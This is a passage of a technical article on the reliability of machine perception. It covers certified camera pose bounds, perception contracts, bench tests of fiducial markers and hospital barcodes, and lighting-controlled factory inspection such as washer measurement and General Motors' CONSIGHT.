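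The percentages make the sets look smaller than they are. A pose has six dimensions, and a box that spans a third of the range in each fills only (1/3)⁶, or 0.14%, of the volume. The average set for the number 30 could therefore span about a third of the range in every dimension. For the sign, 1.17% corresponds to almost half the range in each dimension. Distances ran from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, so that would be almost half a metre of distance. The real sets aren't regular boxes and may well be narrow in the directions that matter, but their volume doesn't show whether they are.

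The sizes also vary a lot. For the number 30, the standard deviation is more than twice the average, so a few sets must have been far larger than the rest. Ladner and colleagues found that poses are hardest to tell apart at long distances, where many images look alike. An aircraft would therefore get its loosest bounds early in the approach.

Speed is another limitation. Filtering the simulated images took less than a quarter of a second. Trimming shrank the sets by a factor of seven to fourteen but took most of the remaining time. An airliner covers well over 100 metres in two seconds. Ladner and colleagues wrote the program in MATLAB and expect it to run faster in another language and on a graphics processor.

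### Training a network against the formula

The projection formula can also serve as a specification for a learned program. A *geometric generative model* is the formula arranged as a neural network, with weights that come from the target's corners instead of from examples. For each pixel and each edge of a convex shape, it calculates a number whose sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside the shape if none of these numbers a₁ to aₙ differ in sign, which is true exactly when

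|a₁| + … + |aₙ| = |a₁ + … + aₙ|.

For 2, 5 and 1, both sides equal 8. For 2, 5 and −1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 6, so the pixel is outside. A neural network can do this arithmetic with its usual building blocks, because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0).

The model can generate any number of images with exactly known poses. Its developers use these images to train a second network, the estimator, to output a pose from an image. Nobody writes down the estimator's internal rule, but the formula determines which answers are correct. A specification needs a written definition of the task, but the program that performs the task can be learned.

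To bound the estimator's error, the developers run it on a dense grid of poses, record the largest error ε, and calculate how much worse it could get between the grid points:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here η is the grid spacing and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the pose changes, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change as the image changes.

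Any pose has a grid pose within η of it, where the estimate is off by at most ε. Moving from one to the other changes the pose by at most η and the estimate by at most L₁L₂(δ + η). Adding these up gives the bound. For the position of the slow-vehicle sign it comes to

50 × (0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 = 433.7 mm.

The guaranteed error bound is larger than the sign's width of 406 mm. About 87% of the bound is ε, the worst error among nearly 1.6 million grid poses. A finer grid would reduce only the rest, and halving the spacing in all six dimensions would take 64 times as many images.

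Classical programs, which match corners in the image to corners of the known shape and solve for the pose, usually come much closer. The developers compared several of them with the estimator on 20,000 generated images of the sign. IPPE is a method designed for flat targets, and RANSAC is an addition that discards badly fitting matches. EPnP and P3P are more general. The errors cover only the poses for which a method gave a usable answer:

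| Method | Poses answered | Median position error | Largest position error | Largest rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained estimator | 100% | 57.3 mm | 339.3 mm | 11.5° |
| IPPE with RANSAC | 83.7% | 3.7 mm | 119.4 mm | 66.5° |
| IPPE | 85.9% | 3.8 mm | 79.4 mm | 79.0° |
| EPnP | 81.8% | 4.9 mm | 564.3 mm | 82.0° |
| P3P | 70.3% | 10.5 mm | 264.8 mm | 74.5° |

An orientation that is wrong by 66° is more dangerous than no answer from a classical program, because the controller can detect that an answer is missing, but a wrong orientation looks like any other answer.

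The developers blame these errors on the sign's shape, a triangle with its corners cut off, which looks the same after a 120° turn. An AprilTag avoids this problem because its code shows which way up it is. But confusing the corners should cause a rotation error of 120°, and none of the errors is that large. Another likely cause is that a small flat target tilted towards the camera looks much like one tilted away from it.

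A designer could combine the two approaches by accepting a classical program's answer only if it lies within the certified bound. That would keep the accuracy of a few millimetres in most cases and catch the largest position errors. It would also catch the large rotation errors, because the estimator bounds rotation too.

### Whole pixels and smooth bounds

That check would be only as reliable as the bound, and the proof of the bound has a gap. The proof assumes that both networks are *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that for some fixed number L, moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. This is reasonable for the estimator, but the generative model outputs pixels that are either 0 or 1. As the camera moves smoothly, the image stays the same until a whole pixel flips. The poses just before and after the flip can be arbitrarily close, but their images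 still differ by a full pixel, so no finite L₁ is large enough for the generative model.

The same developers' method for detecting the sign shows the problem with the assumption. Its proof uses a grid spacing smaller than 1/L₁, so the image at any pose should differ by less than one pixel from the image at the nearest grid pose. The number of differing pixels must be a whole number, so the two images must be identical. But if that held for all poses this close together, someone could move from any pose to any other in steps shorter than 1/L₁ without the image changing, so the sign would look the same from everywhere.

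The value 0.1651 for L₁L₂ is also suspiciously low. It would mean that moving the camera by 300 mm changes the estimated position by at most 50 mm. But half of the estimates in the comparison were within 57 mm of the truth, so any two of those estimates for positions 300 mm apart must be at least 185 mm apart.

A finite Lipschitz constant measured between neighbouring grid points doesn't limit what happens between them. The tests don't cover the poses between grid points either, because the 20,000 poses in the comparison came from the same grid that the developers used to find ε. Many tests therefore support the 433.7 mm figure, but it is not yet a certified bound.

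Counting pixels could probably repair the argument. If moving from any pose to its nearest grid pose flips at most m pixels, the estimate changes by at most L₂√m, and this bound can replace the term containing L₁. The new bound could be much looser, though. Moving the camera 50 mm sideways at a distance of one metre shifts the sign by about 27 pixels, which flips thousands of pixels. Ladner and colleagues avoid the problem because their zones cover every pixel that could be lit at any pose in a box, including poses between the samples.

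### Who can check the assumptions

Both methods need the target to be in full view. If a parked vehicle hides one corner of a sign, a program that looks for that corner may mistake the vehicle's edge for it. A program can partly check for such errors by drawing the target at the estimated pose and comparing the drawing with the photograph, as the detector based on the generative model does. A match shows that the sign could have produced the image, but a picture of the sign on a poster could have produced it too.

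The noise budget is harder to check, because nobody has the clean image to compare with the photograph. Ladner and colleagues set it by experiment at 1% of the pixels, or 3,072 in a 640-by-480 image. Rain or a flickering lamp could later push the noise above that limit. If the program discards every box, at least one assumption must be false. But a false assumption can also leave a few wrong boxes undiscarded, so getting an answer doesn't show that the assumptions hold.

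A stray lit pixel near a corner only makes the certified set larger, but a missing pixel at the corner can make the program exclude the true pose. Ladner and colleagues therefore assume that noise never removes pixels along the target's edges, which they justify by the event camera's sensitivity to edges. However, an event camera responds to change, so an edge that stays still in its view may produce no signal. Snow can also cover a painted edge, and wear can erase it. Airport staff can inspect runway markings for wear, but they can't check every edge at the moment an aircraft approaches.

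Cleaning up the image in the sign experiment shrank the average set from 5.54% of the range to 1.17%. But for the same reason, the guarantee no longer applies if the filter removes an edge pixel along with the noise, so the filter needs its own proof that it preserves the edges.

Other objects in the image cause further problems. Ladner and colleagues assume that the target is the only object in the image. The generative-model method allows some clutter. It divides the pose range into cells, makes a mask for each cell that covers every pixel the target could light from that cell, and removes everything outside the mask. If no clutter remains inside the mask, the method is claimed to return a single answer. If a limited amount remains, it is claimed to return a list of answers that includes a good one. Both claims also depend on the faulty Lipschitz step.

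The test used 27 cells and 1,320 camera frames of a model runway 30 cm long. It covered only 20 cm in each of two directions and 0.2 radians of tilt, with the sideways position fixed. Twelve example frames show that the masks can remove the clutter and keep the runway markings, but not how often they fail.

An airport's access rules already limit some of the clutter by keeping people and vehicles off a runway in use, but nobody has similar control over what stands behind a road sign. Avoiding false accepts in noisy images requires an even stronger assumption, that every image without the target differs from every image of the target by more than the noise limit. Checking this would require knowing what everything else in the world can look like, which the known shape was meant to make unnecessary.

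The camera and the target also have to match their descriptions. A technician can measure the focal length, and Ladner and colleagues' method can include a margin for errors in that measurement or in the target's dimensions. A surveyor can measure where a sign stands, but the attachment assumption still applies. If a road crew moves the sign without updating the map, the vehicle will get its own position wrong, like the robot with the swapped AprilTags.

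### From a bounded error to a safe controller

Whether an error bound is small enough depends on the machine that uses it. A *perception contract* links the two. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that assigns to each true state x of the system a set M(x) of readings that the perception program may give. Let R be a set of safe states in which the system is supposed to stay. The contract has two conditions:

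- *Conformance*: for every state in R and every environment considered, the program's actual reading belongs to M(x).
- *Correctness*: for every state in R and every reading in M(x), the controller's response keeps the system in R.

Suppose a car measures its distance from the centre of the lane and, at each step, moves back towards the centre by half the measured distance. It is safe within 0.5 metres of the centre. If it starts in that range and the measurement is never off by more than b metres, its next distance is at most 0.25 + b/2, which stays within 0.5 as long as b is no more than 0.5. This proves that the car stays safe using only a bound on the measurement error, without any reference to images. Real vehicles have more complicated dynamics, but control engineers have well-developed tools for such proofs.

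Conformance is the condition that involves images, and for a learned detector it is usually checked with data. Miao and colleagues describe an earlier contract for a lane-keeping system. Other researchers proved that contract correct by analysing the program, but they could check conformance only against recorded inputs and outputs. Certified pose estimation could replace that check with a proof if the vehicle steers by a target of known shape and the environment assumptions hold. Ladner and colleagues suggest passing their certified sets to a program that tracks all the states the vehicle could be in and narrows them down with each new image.

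Some verification methods skip the pose estimate. Ladner and colleagues point to work that uses regions of poses with identical images, which exist because pixels are coarse. The controller gives the same command everywhere in such a region, so it is enough to prove that command safe from every pose in the region. This still requires a camera model that gives the right image for each pose.

Miao and colleagues wanted to use contracts while a car is driving, when nobody knows its true state. They inverted the contract so that it maps a reading to the set of true states that could have produced it. A neural network trained on examples estimates that set, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in it. For instance, if the camera reading is compatible with the car ahead being 20 or 30 metres away, the car behaves as if the distance were 20 metres.

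They tested this in simulation on cars that used the learned detectors YOLO and LaneNet to follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead in varied weather. The correction kept the cars safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe. In the corrected scenarios, the cars took 2.8% longer to finish on average.

Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to sets that did not include the true state, so conformance failed in just the cases where the cars needed it. The original system had failed in all 45 scenarios, so the 73% success rate is not the chance of a safe drive. Experts also have to decide in advance which conditions, such as fog or rain, the contract should cover.

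### Probabilities instead of worst cases

Other methods allow for some perception failures and try to bound how often they occur. Ladner and colleagues mention *conformal prediction*, which uses the errors on a set of examples to choose an error margin that should cover, say, 95% of new cases. It works with any estimator and needs no formula for the target, but the new cases have to resemble the examples.

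In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far that resemblance holds. They divide the possible states into small cells and count how often the perception program mistakes one cell for another. If it misplaces the car in 6 of 200 runs through some cell, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. They keep the whole interval instead of the single figure of 3%, and build many such intervals into a model of the system called an *interval Markov decision process*.

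A model-checking program then searches for the worst combination of error rates that the intervals allow. This proves that, if the real rates lie within the intervals, the system meets its safety requirement with probability at least 1 − β. The proof treats the controller and the vehicle's dynamics as known.

For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect more runs and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there still lie within the old intervals. If fog raised the count from 6 to 30 in 200, this probability would drop sharply. With β at 1% and γ at 5%, the designer can be 95% confident that the system is safe at least 99% of the time. In the remaining 5% of cases, the 99% figure doesn't apply and the system may be much less safe.

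Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car must build momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A vision program estimated the car's position from pictures of the scene. The method could distinguish environments like the original from those that had changed.

The approach doesn't need a known shape or a hand-written definition of what the camera sees, so it could in principle cover scenes for which nobody can write a projection formula. But the runs have to be representative of the place where the system will operate, and the value of γ depends partly on the designer's prior beliefs about the error rates. The check also takes place before deployment, so if the designer collects the runs in October, the first snowfall may change the error rates while β and γ stay the same.

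## Bench tests: how often markers and barcodes fail

A proof about a marker program applies only while its assumptions hold, so engineers measure how often real programs go wrong by running them on images or labels whose right answers they already know. Markers with long codes have produced very few false accepts in these tests, but many missed reads once the marker is small, tilted, blurred or partly covered.

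### False accepts in ordinary photographs

Wang and Olson ran the original AprilTag program and their own AprilTag 2 on 421,049 photographs of ordinary scenes with no tags in them, so every reported tag was a false accept. Both programs used the 36h11 tag set and corrected up to two wrong bits.

| Program | Four-sided candidates | False accepts expected from random bits | False accepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
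| Original AprilTag | 51,075,971 | 1,164 | 145 |
| AprilTag 2 | 13,623,725 | 310 | 6 |

The expected numbers are based on the rate of one in 44,000, which counts all four orientations. The original program made about an eighth as many false accepts as random bits would produce, and AprilTag 2 made about a fiftieth as many.

One reason is that a window or a light switch usually looks like a simple pattern rather than random bits, and Olson had left simple patterns out of the codebook. Image noise does resemble random bits, but AprilTag 2 is less likely than the old program to fit a four-sided outline to it. That probably explains why AprilTag 2 found about a quarter as many candidates but made only one twenty-fourth as many false accepts.

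Six events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in a million candidates to one in six million. AprilTag 2 made one false accept per 70,000 photographs, and a camera taking 30 images a second takes that many in 39 minutes. A robot that runs all day would therefore need a second check or a program that repairs fewer bits.

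Krogius and colleagues ran a similar test on 207,920 photographs with two newer sets of markers, using 1,500 markers from 41h12 and 35 from 21h7, a small circular design with 21 bits. Each row below shows how many false accepts needed exactly the number of repairs listed. The expected numbers again include all four orientations.

| Bits repaired | 41h12: expected | 41h12: found | 21h7: expected | 21h7: found |
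|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 409 | 85 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 8,592 | 1,867 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 85,916 | 22,266 |
| 3 | 177 | 44 | 544,136 | 165,862 |

Krogius and colleagues counted only one orientation of each marker, so they expected 44.3 false accepts for 41h12 in the last row, almost exactly what they found. Counting all four orientations makes the expected number four times as high, so the markers produced about a quarter as many false accepts as random bits would.

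With up to two repairs, the short code, 21h7, produced 24,218 false accepts, about one for every nine photographs, while the long code, 41h12, produced four in the whole collection. Long codes make false accepts rare, and a square or circular border does little to prevent them.

### Missed reads

A camera that detects a marker every time can miss it almost every time from a few metres farther away. Kang, Park and Kim (2026), in *Development of an Autonomous Mobile Robot System Capable of Tracking Workers*, built a factory robot that follows a worker wearing a marker from ArUco, another widely used family of square black-and-white markers. In bright, even light, the robot's camera detected the marker every time up to 5 metres, 83% of the time at 6 metres, 51% at 8 metres and less than 1% beyond 9 metres.

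The drop is steep because all of a marker's cells become too small to distinguish at about the same distance. A marker twice as far away appears half as wide, and once a cell is only a pixel or two wide, the camera blends it with its neighbours. A bigger marker or a sharper camera extends the range, so the 5-metre limit applies only to Kang and colleagues' equipment.

Detection can also fail when the camera is too close to the marker. In *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026), a paper on drone landing pads, a standard ArUco marker was detectable in 78.89% of the tested combinations of distance and angle. It failed at close range, where its border no longer fitted in the picture. Designers can avoid this by putting smaller markers inside the large one. Krogius and colleagues nested three tags in a pad 90 cm wide, and a drone with a 640-by-480 camera could detect the pad from 8 cm to about 16 metres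 away.

A marker tilted by 60° appears half as wide in the image as it does face-on, and at 75° about a quarter as wide. Accordingly, in *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (2025), the maximum range of ArUco markers shrank in every set-up as the tilt increased from 0° to 75°.

In *Experimental Validation of Human-Readable Coded Targets for Cross-Platform Photogrammetry*, Raykovska, Borisov and colleagues (2026) tilted a board of printed targets in steps of 15° and varied the light from 8 to 986 lux. When the board faced the camera in normal light, each type of target had a detection rate above 80%. The rates were probably limited by the size of some targets, which were only half a centimetre wide. AprilTag had the highest rates across the angles, but its rates also fell at steep tilts. All the types did worse at 8 lux, and putting the camera out of focus affected the smallest targets most.

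Glare causes errors in reading a marker's code. *Spacecraft Fiducial Marker for Autonomous Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2026) reports tests of a marker on satin-finished metal. At 30 cm, reflections made a program that tolerated three wrong bits miss the marker, while one that tolerated five read it at every distance tested. Tolerating more wrong bits also increases false accepts.

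### Covered corners and wrong orientations

*BlobBoards* (Pritts, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent comparison and introduces a marker that partly relies on learning. A BlobBoard is a printed square with hundreds of blurry dark dots of different sizes in random positions. A program finds the dots in a photograph, and a neural network converts the area around each dot into 128 numbers. The program matches these numbers with those from the original pattern, then looks for a single position and orientation of the board that fits many of the matches.

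Pritts and colleagues mounted 30 markers of each kind on a panel, in widths of 4, 6 and 12 cm. They photographed the panel from 1, 2 and 3 metres, turning it from edge-on through face-on to edge-on again. A motion-capture system measured the true poses. For the occlusion test, they digitally masked part of each marker, always starting at one corner.

| | AprilTag | ArUco | BlobBoards |
|---|---|---|---|
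| Markers read, all sizes | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| Markers read, 4 cm only | 69% | 45% | 78% |
| Markers read, 10% of area covered | 11% | 23% | 80% |
| Markers read, 50% of area covered | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Orientations wrong by more than 10° | 124 | 152 | 33 |
| Average time per image | 0.11 s | 0.04 s | 2.03 s |

The mask is a severe test for square markers because it always removes a corner and part of two edges, and the programs that detect these markers need the whole outline. A thumb over the middle of the grid might do less harm, but Pritts and colleagues didn't test that.

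The unmasked comparison may somewhat favor BlobBoards, because Pritts and colleagues ran AprilTag with a setting that searches for outlines at half the image's resolution, which saves time but can miss small markers. The BlobBoard program also needed a graphics processor, while the other two ran on an ordinary processor.

The wrong orientations matter more for safety than the difference in detection rates. AprilTag read about 1,265 markers, and roughly one reading in ten gave the right marker number but an orientation more than 10° off. Most of these errors occur because the tilt of a small flat target is ambiguous. AprilTag made 3 of these errors at one metre and 94 at three metres.

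### Learned readers of coded markers

Other researchers keep the coded square and train a neural network to find it. In *YoloTag* (2024), a drone flew figure-of-eight paths past markers. The AprilTag program often failed to find all of them and was more sensitive to blur than the trained detector. The published scores measure how closely the estimated flight path matched the real one, not the rate of missed or false reads.

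*About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) examines the trade-off between missed markers and wrong readings. A trained detector recognised markers that a conventional program had missed, mostly in blurred or out-of-focus images. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold produced more correct readings but also more wrong ones. The designer of a conventional program makes a similar choice when setting how many bits it may repair, but can calculate the effect in advance, which nobody can do for a network's confidence threshold.

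If the network only proposes where a marker might be, an ordinary program can still read the cells and look up the code, so the codebook's guaranteed limit of eight misread cells still applies. *A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM* (2026) describes a learned pipeline in which the network also decides the marker's identity, and its answer no longer has to be within two bits of a listed code.

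BlobBoards fall between these designs. The program has a written rule that at least nine dots must fit one pose, but it also requires at least half of those dots to reach a similarity score of 0.6 from the network. Pritts and colleagues report no wrong identities among 1,346 readings, but the program only had to choose among 30 boards that were all in the picture. AprilTag's six false accepts, by contrast, came from 13.6 million candidates in scenes without tags.

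### What a missed read costs

False accepts are very rare when a tag has a long code and the decoder corrects few bit errors. Missed reads can normally be ruled out only within the tag's design range, so a safe machine has to expect them. *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* (2025) goes further, claiming that tags are so distinctive that both kinds of error normally have no chance of occurring.

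If the marker disappears from view, Kang and colleagues' robot keeps heading for the worker's last known position, and recognises the worker by number when the marker reappears. To avoid hitting people, the robot uses a laser scanner rather than the marker. The scanner detects obstacles, including the worker being followed, so a missed read may send the robot to an outdated position but doesn't stop it from detecting people.

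A false accept is harder to handle because it looks like a normal reading. A robot that misreads a wall marker may place itself in another room and keep driving. It can guard against this by comparing the reading with its previous position, since it can't have moved ten metres between two images. A scanner that reads one patient number after another can't make this kind of check.

### Misread wristbands

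Barcodes did very well in bench tests before hospitals found problems. For Ohio University's *Code 16K and Code 49 Data Integrity Test*, a robot moved labels under four laser scanners. The labels were on surfaces found in health care, such as wristbands and test tubes. Of 69 million characters decoded, 23 were wrong. Supermarket UPC codes accounted for 21 of the errors and Code 128, the standard type in hospital laboratories, for one. The university estimated Code 128's error rate at between one character in 2.8 million and one in 37 million, with 95% confidence.

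At Emory University, some patients' wristbands scanned as the wrong number when staff used them for bedside blood-sugar tests. In *Patient Misidentifications Caused by Errors in Standard Bar Code Technology*, Snyder, Carter and colleagues (2010) took these wristbands out of use and rescanned them with five scanner models, using clean printed copies of the same barcodes as controls. A single barcode produced as many as three different wrong numbers. The scanner in the blood-sugar meter performed worst of the five.

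Charles Hawker, who wrote an editorial about the study, said in a podcast with co-author Fantz (2010) that one brand of scanner returned no wrong numbers and reported an error instead. The same damaged label could therefore cause a missed read on one scanner and a false accept on another.

Hawker puts Emory's error rate at about one in 84,000. Fantz says the rate was more than 10 to 15 times the accepted estimate, which she gives as one in ten million, but Hawker's figure is 119 times that estimate. The figures would agree if Hawker was counting whole barcodes and Fantz was counting characters, with roughly 8 to 12 characters in a patient number. Hawker also mixes units in his own comparison, quoting Ohio's range as errors per barcode when the university had counted characters. Snyder and colleagues' bench test could not measure the error rate for ordinary wristbands, because they had selected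 ones that had already failed.

The printers were the main cause of these errors. They use a row of tiny elements to heat a special plastic, which makes black marks, and a dirty or broken element leaves a white streak. At Emory the streaks ran parallel to the bars, so they could change a bar's width and therefore the number it encoded. Some barcodes were also too small for the scanner's resolution.

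Code 128 includes a check character that should catch such errors. The reader multiplies each character's value by its position, adds the products to a starting value, and divides by 103. The remainder must match the check character. Because 103 is prime, one wrong character in a number of this length always changes the remainder, but two wrong characters can cancel out. Code 128 can store digits in pairs, with a starting value of 105. For the number 12345678, the sum is

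105 + 1 × 12 + 2 × 34 + 3 × 56 + 4 × 78 = 665.

If the scanner reads 12346075 instead, the third product rises by 12 and the fourth falls by 12. The sum is still 665, so the wrong number passes the check.

If errors in several characters were random, about one misread in 103 would pass. But a damaged wristband stays on the patient's arm, and people tend to scan it again until the device accepts the code. Although rescanning is the usual remedy for a missed read, each new scan of a damaged label is another chance for a wrong number to pass.

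A scanner can also skip the check if it misidentifies the barcode's type. Fantz reports that some scanners mistook the Code 128 barcode for Interleaved 2 of 5, which doesn't require a check digit. Setting the scanner to accept only Code 128 prevents this.

Emory dealt with the streaks by turning the barcode 90 degrees on the label. A streak then crosses all the bars instead of running along one, which leaves their widths unchanged and makes the fault easy to see. A solid black line printed under the barcode also reveals streaks, if someone checks it. Hawker recommends a *verifier*, a device that grades printed barcodes from A to F, and says that only grades A to C are good enough to use. Fantz points out in *Is Code 128 an acceptable bar code standard for patient identification* that neither turning nor verifying the label prevents later wear, and she favours two-dimensional codes that can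 correct for damage.

### Objects designed for a learned detector

People can also reshape objects to suit a learned detector. Earlier researchers had shown that small, carefully calculated changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Unadversarial Examples* (2021), Salman and colleagues used the same sensitivity to make objects easier to recognise.

They start with a trained network and a blank sticker or surface texture. A program places the pattern on many images of the object, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's confidence in the right answer, and adjusts the pattern accordingly. It repeats this with varied positions and views. The result often looks like colourful noise to a person.

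These patterns improved recognition on standard image collections, including images with added blur, fog or other degradation. They also helped a simulated drone find its landing pad in bad weather, and printed versions helped a network recognise toy vehicles in real photographs. Adding them can be a cheap improvement for someone who already has a learned detector and controls the objects it must recognise.

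A sticker optimised for an aeroplane has no codebook or other written definition, though. It works because one particular network responds to it with high confidence, and nobody can state which other images would get the same response. After retraining, the network might respond less strongly to the same sticker. Putting the sticker on a van might also make the network report an aeroplane, which would break the attachment assumption.

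A designer can choose a printed pattern by formula and still train the program that reads it, as with BlobBoards. At steep angles, the program usually still found the dots, but its network matched them less reliably because it had trained on few such views.

### Ordinary use and tampering

The overall detection rates in these comparisons depend on which conditions the testers chose. AprilTag's 74% includes views from almost edge-on, which few installations would rely on. By Kang and colleagues' figures, a robot that spends 90% of its time within 5 metres of the worker and the rest at 8 metres would detect the marker about 95% of the time. The same robot would detect it only 75% of the time if it spent half its time at 8 metres.

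*Real-Time Assessment of Rodent Engagement Using ArUco Markers* describes tracking laboratory rodents that wore markers, under light the researchers considered sufficient. One camera identified the markers in 61.9% of frames, another filming the same sessions identified them in only 15.5%, and the two combined reached 68.3%. The researchers attribute some of the misses to motion blur, and a test of the same markers held still and facing the camera would not have predicted these rates.

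The results of false-accept tests also depend on the setting. Wang and Olson's photographs show ordinary scenes, but a warehouse wall covered with printed labels might contain more patterns that resemble tags. An engineer can measure the false-accept rate there by running the program on recordings from the warehouse before anyone puts up a marker.

Deliberate tampering is harder to measure, because the person doing it can choose conditions in which the program fails. Pritts and colleagues' occlusion test suggests that tape over one corner would usually prevent an AprilTag from being detected, and anyone can print a copy of a valid tag. How often either happens depends on who can reach the markers and what they would gain, so a designer has to guard against both with locks, fences and inspections.

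## Factory studies: inspection under controlled lighting

Most factory parts carry no marker, so inspection has to rely on images of the part itself. Engineers control the light, the lens and the part's position until a simple written rule is enough. The rule works only on images made with that lamp and lens, so they are as much a part of the definition as the program is.

### Light, lenses and fixtures

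*Backlighting* places a part between a bright panel and the camera. A steel washer lit this way appears as a black ring on white, whatever its colour or finish, without the highlights, oil stains and shadow visible when it is photographed on a table under a ceiling lamp. The program can therefore treat every dark pixel as part of the washer. Backlighting also hides the surface, so a scratched washer looks the same as a perfect one.

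Through an ordinary lens, a part looks bigger when it is closer. At a distance of 200 mm, a 20 mm washer that sits 1 mm too high looks about 0.1 mm wider. A *telecentric lens* accepts only light travelling parallel to its axis, which keeps the image the same size when the part shifts along that axis. *Prompt-to-prescription* (2026), a paper on lens design, gives the diameter of a screw as a typical measurement that needs such a lens. Its view is narrow because the lens has to be at least as wide as the area it views. The system in *Precision Measurement Method of Large Shaft Diameter Based on Dual Camera System* avoids this limit by placing one telecentric lens over each edge of a large shaft.

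Engineers measure surface heights, which a silhouette does not show, by projecting a thin line of light onto the part at an angle and viewing it from above. If the light arrives at an angle α from the vertical, a surface raised by h shifts the line sideways by h tan α. At 45°, a 2 mm step moves the line by 2 mm.

A fixture holds the part in a known pose, so the program doesn't have to search for it, and a hood keeps out daylight. *Image Pattern Recognition in Industrial Inspection* (Vanderbrug and Nagel, 1979), a survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, advised factories to view parts from a fixed place in a known orientation and to control the lighting. It also noted that the part's colour and reflectivity are often outside the inspection designer's control.

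### Inspecting a washer

Suppose a washer should be 20 mm across with a 10 mm hole. The camera has 2,500 pixels across an 80 mm view, so each pixel covers 32 µm (thousandths of a millimetre). The backlight has a brightness of 200 and the washer a brightness of 20. The program then works as follows:

1. It marks every pixel darker than 110, halfway between the two levels, as metal.
2. It groups marked pixels that touch. There should be exactly one group. Two groups mean a second part or some debris.
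3. It counts pixels. A correct washer covers about 230,000 and surrounds one bright hole of about 77,000. A washer without a hole fails here, and so do two overlapping washers, which form one group with too large an area.
4. It locates the edge to a fraction of a pixel. If neighbouring pixels across the edge read 20, 83, 173 and 200, the brightness reaches 110 three tenths of the way from the second pixel to the third.
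5. It calculates the diameter from the edge positions, converts it to millimetres and compares it with the limits on the engineering drawing.

None of these steps requires example images, but they depend on the lamp's brightness. The edge in step 4 is blurred over about two pixels. If the lamp dims by a fifth and the threshold stays at 110, the detected edge moves outward by about 0.3 pixels on each side, and the washer measures about 20 µm too wide. A program can prevent this by resetting the threshold for each image, much as the AprilTag decoder does using the marker's border.

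### From pixel size to a pass limit

Ozarkar, Salunke and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Dimensional, Vision-Based Measurement for Experimental Characterization of Planar Compliant Mechanisms*, use the same scale of 32 µm per pixel over 80 mm as an example. They report that modern methods can locate an edge to within 0.05 to 0.10 pixels under suitable conditions. Taking the larger figure as the standard uncertainty gives 3.2 µm per edge. A diameter depends on two edges, and if their errors are independent, they combine to

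√(3.2² + 3.2²) = 4.5 µm.

Suppose calibration, temperature and slight tilting add another 4 µm. The total is then √(4.5² + 4²), or about 6 µm.

The drawing allows diameters from 19.950 to 20.050 mm. If the factory passes every washer that measures within this range, one whose true diameter is just over 20.050 mm passes almost half the time. Moving both limits inward by 12 µm, twice the uncertainty, cuts that chance to about 2%. But a good washer of 20.030 mm now fails about 9% of the time, because the upper pass limit is only 20.038 mm. The factory has to weigh the cost of passing a bad washer against the cost of scrapping good ones.

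This calculation assumes that the conversion from pixels to millimetres is correct. An operator normally sets it by measuring a reference gauge of known diameter. In *Enhancing Diameter Measurement Accuracy in Machine Vision Applications*, Poyraz, Dirik and colleagues (2025) set the conversion with a 5 mm glass gauge and then measured gauges from 1 to 12 mm. The errors were larger for diameters further from 5 mm, and three edge-finding programs produced similar errors.

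A constant offset would explain this pattern. Suppose each pixel covers 10 µm and every silhouette comes out one pixel too narrow. The 5 mm gauge then measures 499 pixels instead of 500, so the conversion becomes 10.02 µm per pixel. A 12 mm part measures 1,199 pixels, which the program converts to 12.014 mm. The system is right at 5 mm but 14 µm off at 12 mm, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove the error. Measuring gauges of several sizes reveals the problem. Poyraz and colleagues used several gauges to reduce errors from 13–114 µm to 1–2 µm.

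### CONSIGHT and the SRI module

General Motors began connecting cameras to computers in the late 1960s, according to *Development and Application of Vision Systems in General Motors*. In January 1977 the company installed a system at its Delco Electronics plant that located a chip on a metal heat sink, using infrared light and a camera with only 50 by 50 pixels. Vanderbrug and Nagel describe how the system rejected broken or badly tilted chips and guided electrical test probes onto the rest.

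SRI International, a research institute in California, developed a more general system, the SRI vision module. It converted the image to black and white, traced the part's outline and calculated seven features: the perimeter, the square root of the area, the total area of the holes, the smallest, largest and average radius, and the ratio of perimeter to area. These values don't change when the part moves or turns on the table, so the part needed no fixture, though it had to lie in one of a few stable positions. In one demonstration, four kinds of foundry casting had seven such positions between them.

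People chose the features, and the SRI module learned a decision tree from sample parts. It found the feature with the widest gap between groups of parts, split them there, and repeated this until the tree separated all seven positions. For the castings, the first split used the smallest radius. An engineer could read the finished tree and check every threshold. For inspecting lamp bases, the user wrote the whole procedure, which checked that there were two contacts, the correct distance apart and in the correct position on the base.

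Silhouette systems had two main limitations, according to a patent text from the European Patent Office. Objects had to contrast strongly with their background, and they could not touch, or their images would merge into a single blob. Contrast is a problem in a foundry, where dark castings travel on a dirty, opaque belt.

General Motors solved the contrast problem with CONSIGHT, which created a silhouette from the part's height. In the arrangement described in a 1982 overview from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), two slanted sheets of light met in a line across the conveyor belt. When a part passed, its raised top intercepted the light, so the line split in two and its usual place went dark. A camera with a single row of pixels was aimed at that place and recorded the outline row by row as the belt moved. With only one light, a tall part would have cast a shadow on the line before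 reaching it, so a second light from the other side filled in that shadow. CONSIGHT then identified the part with the same kind of features as the SRI module.

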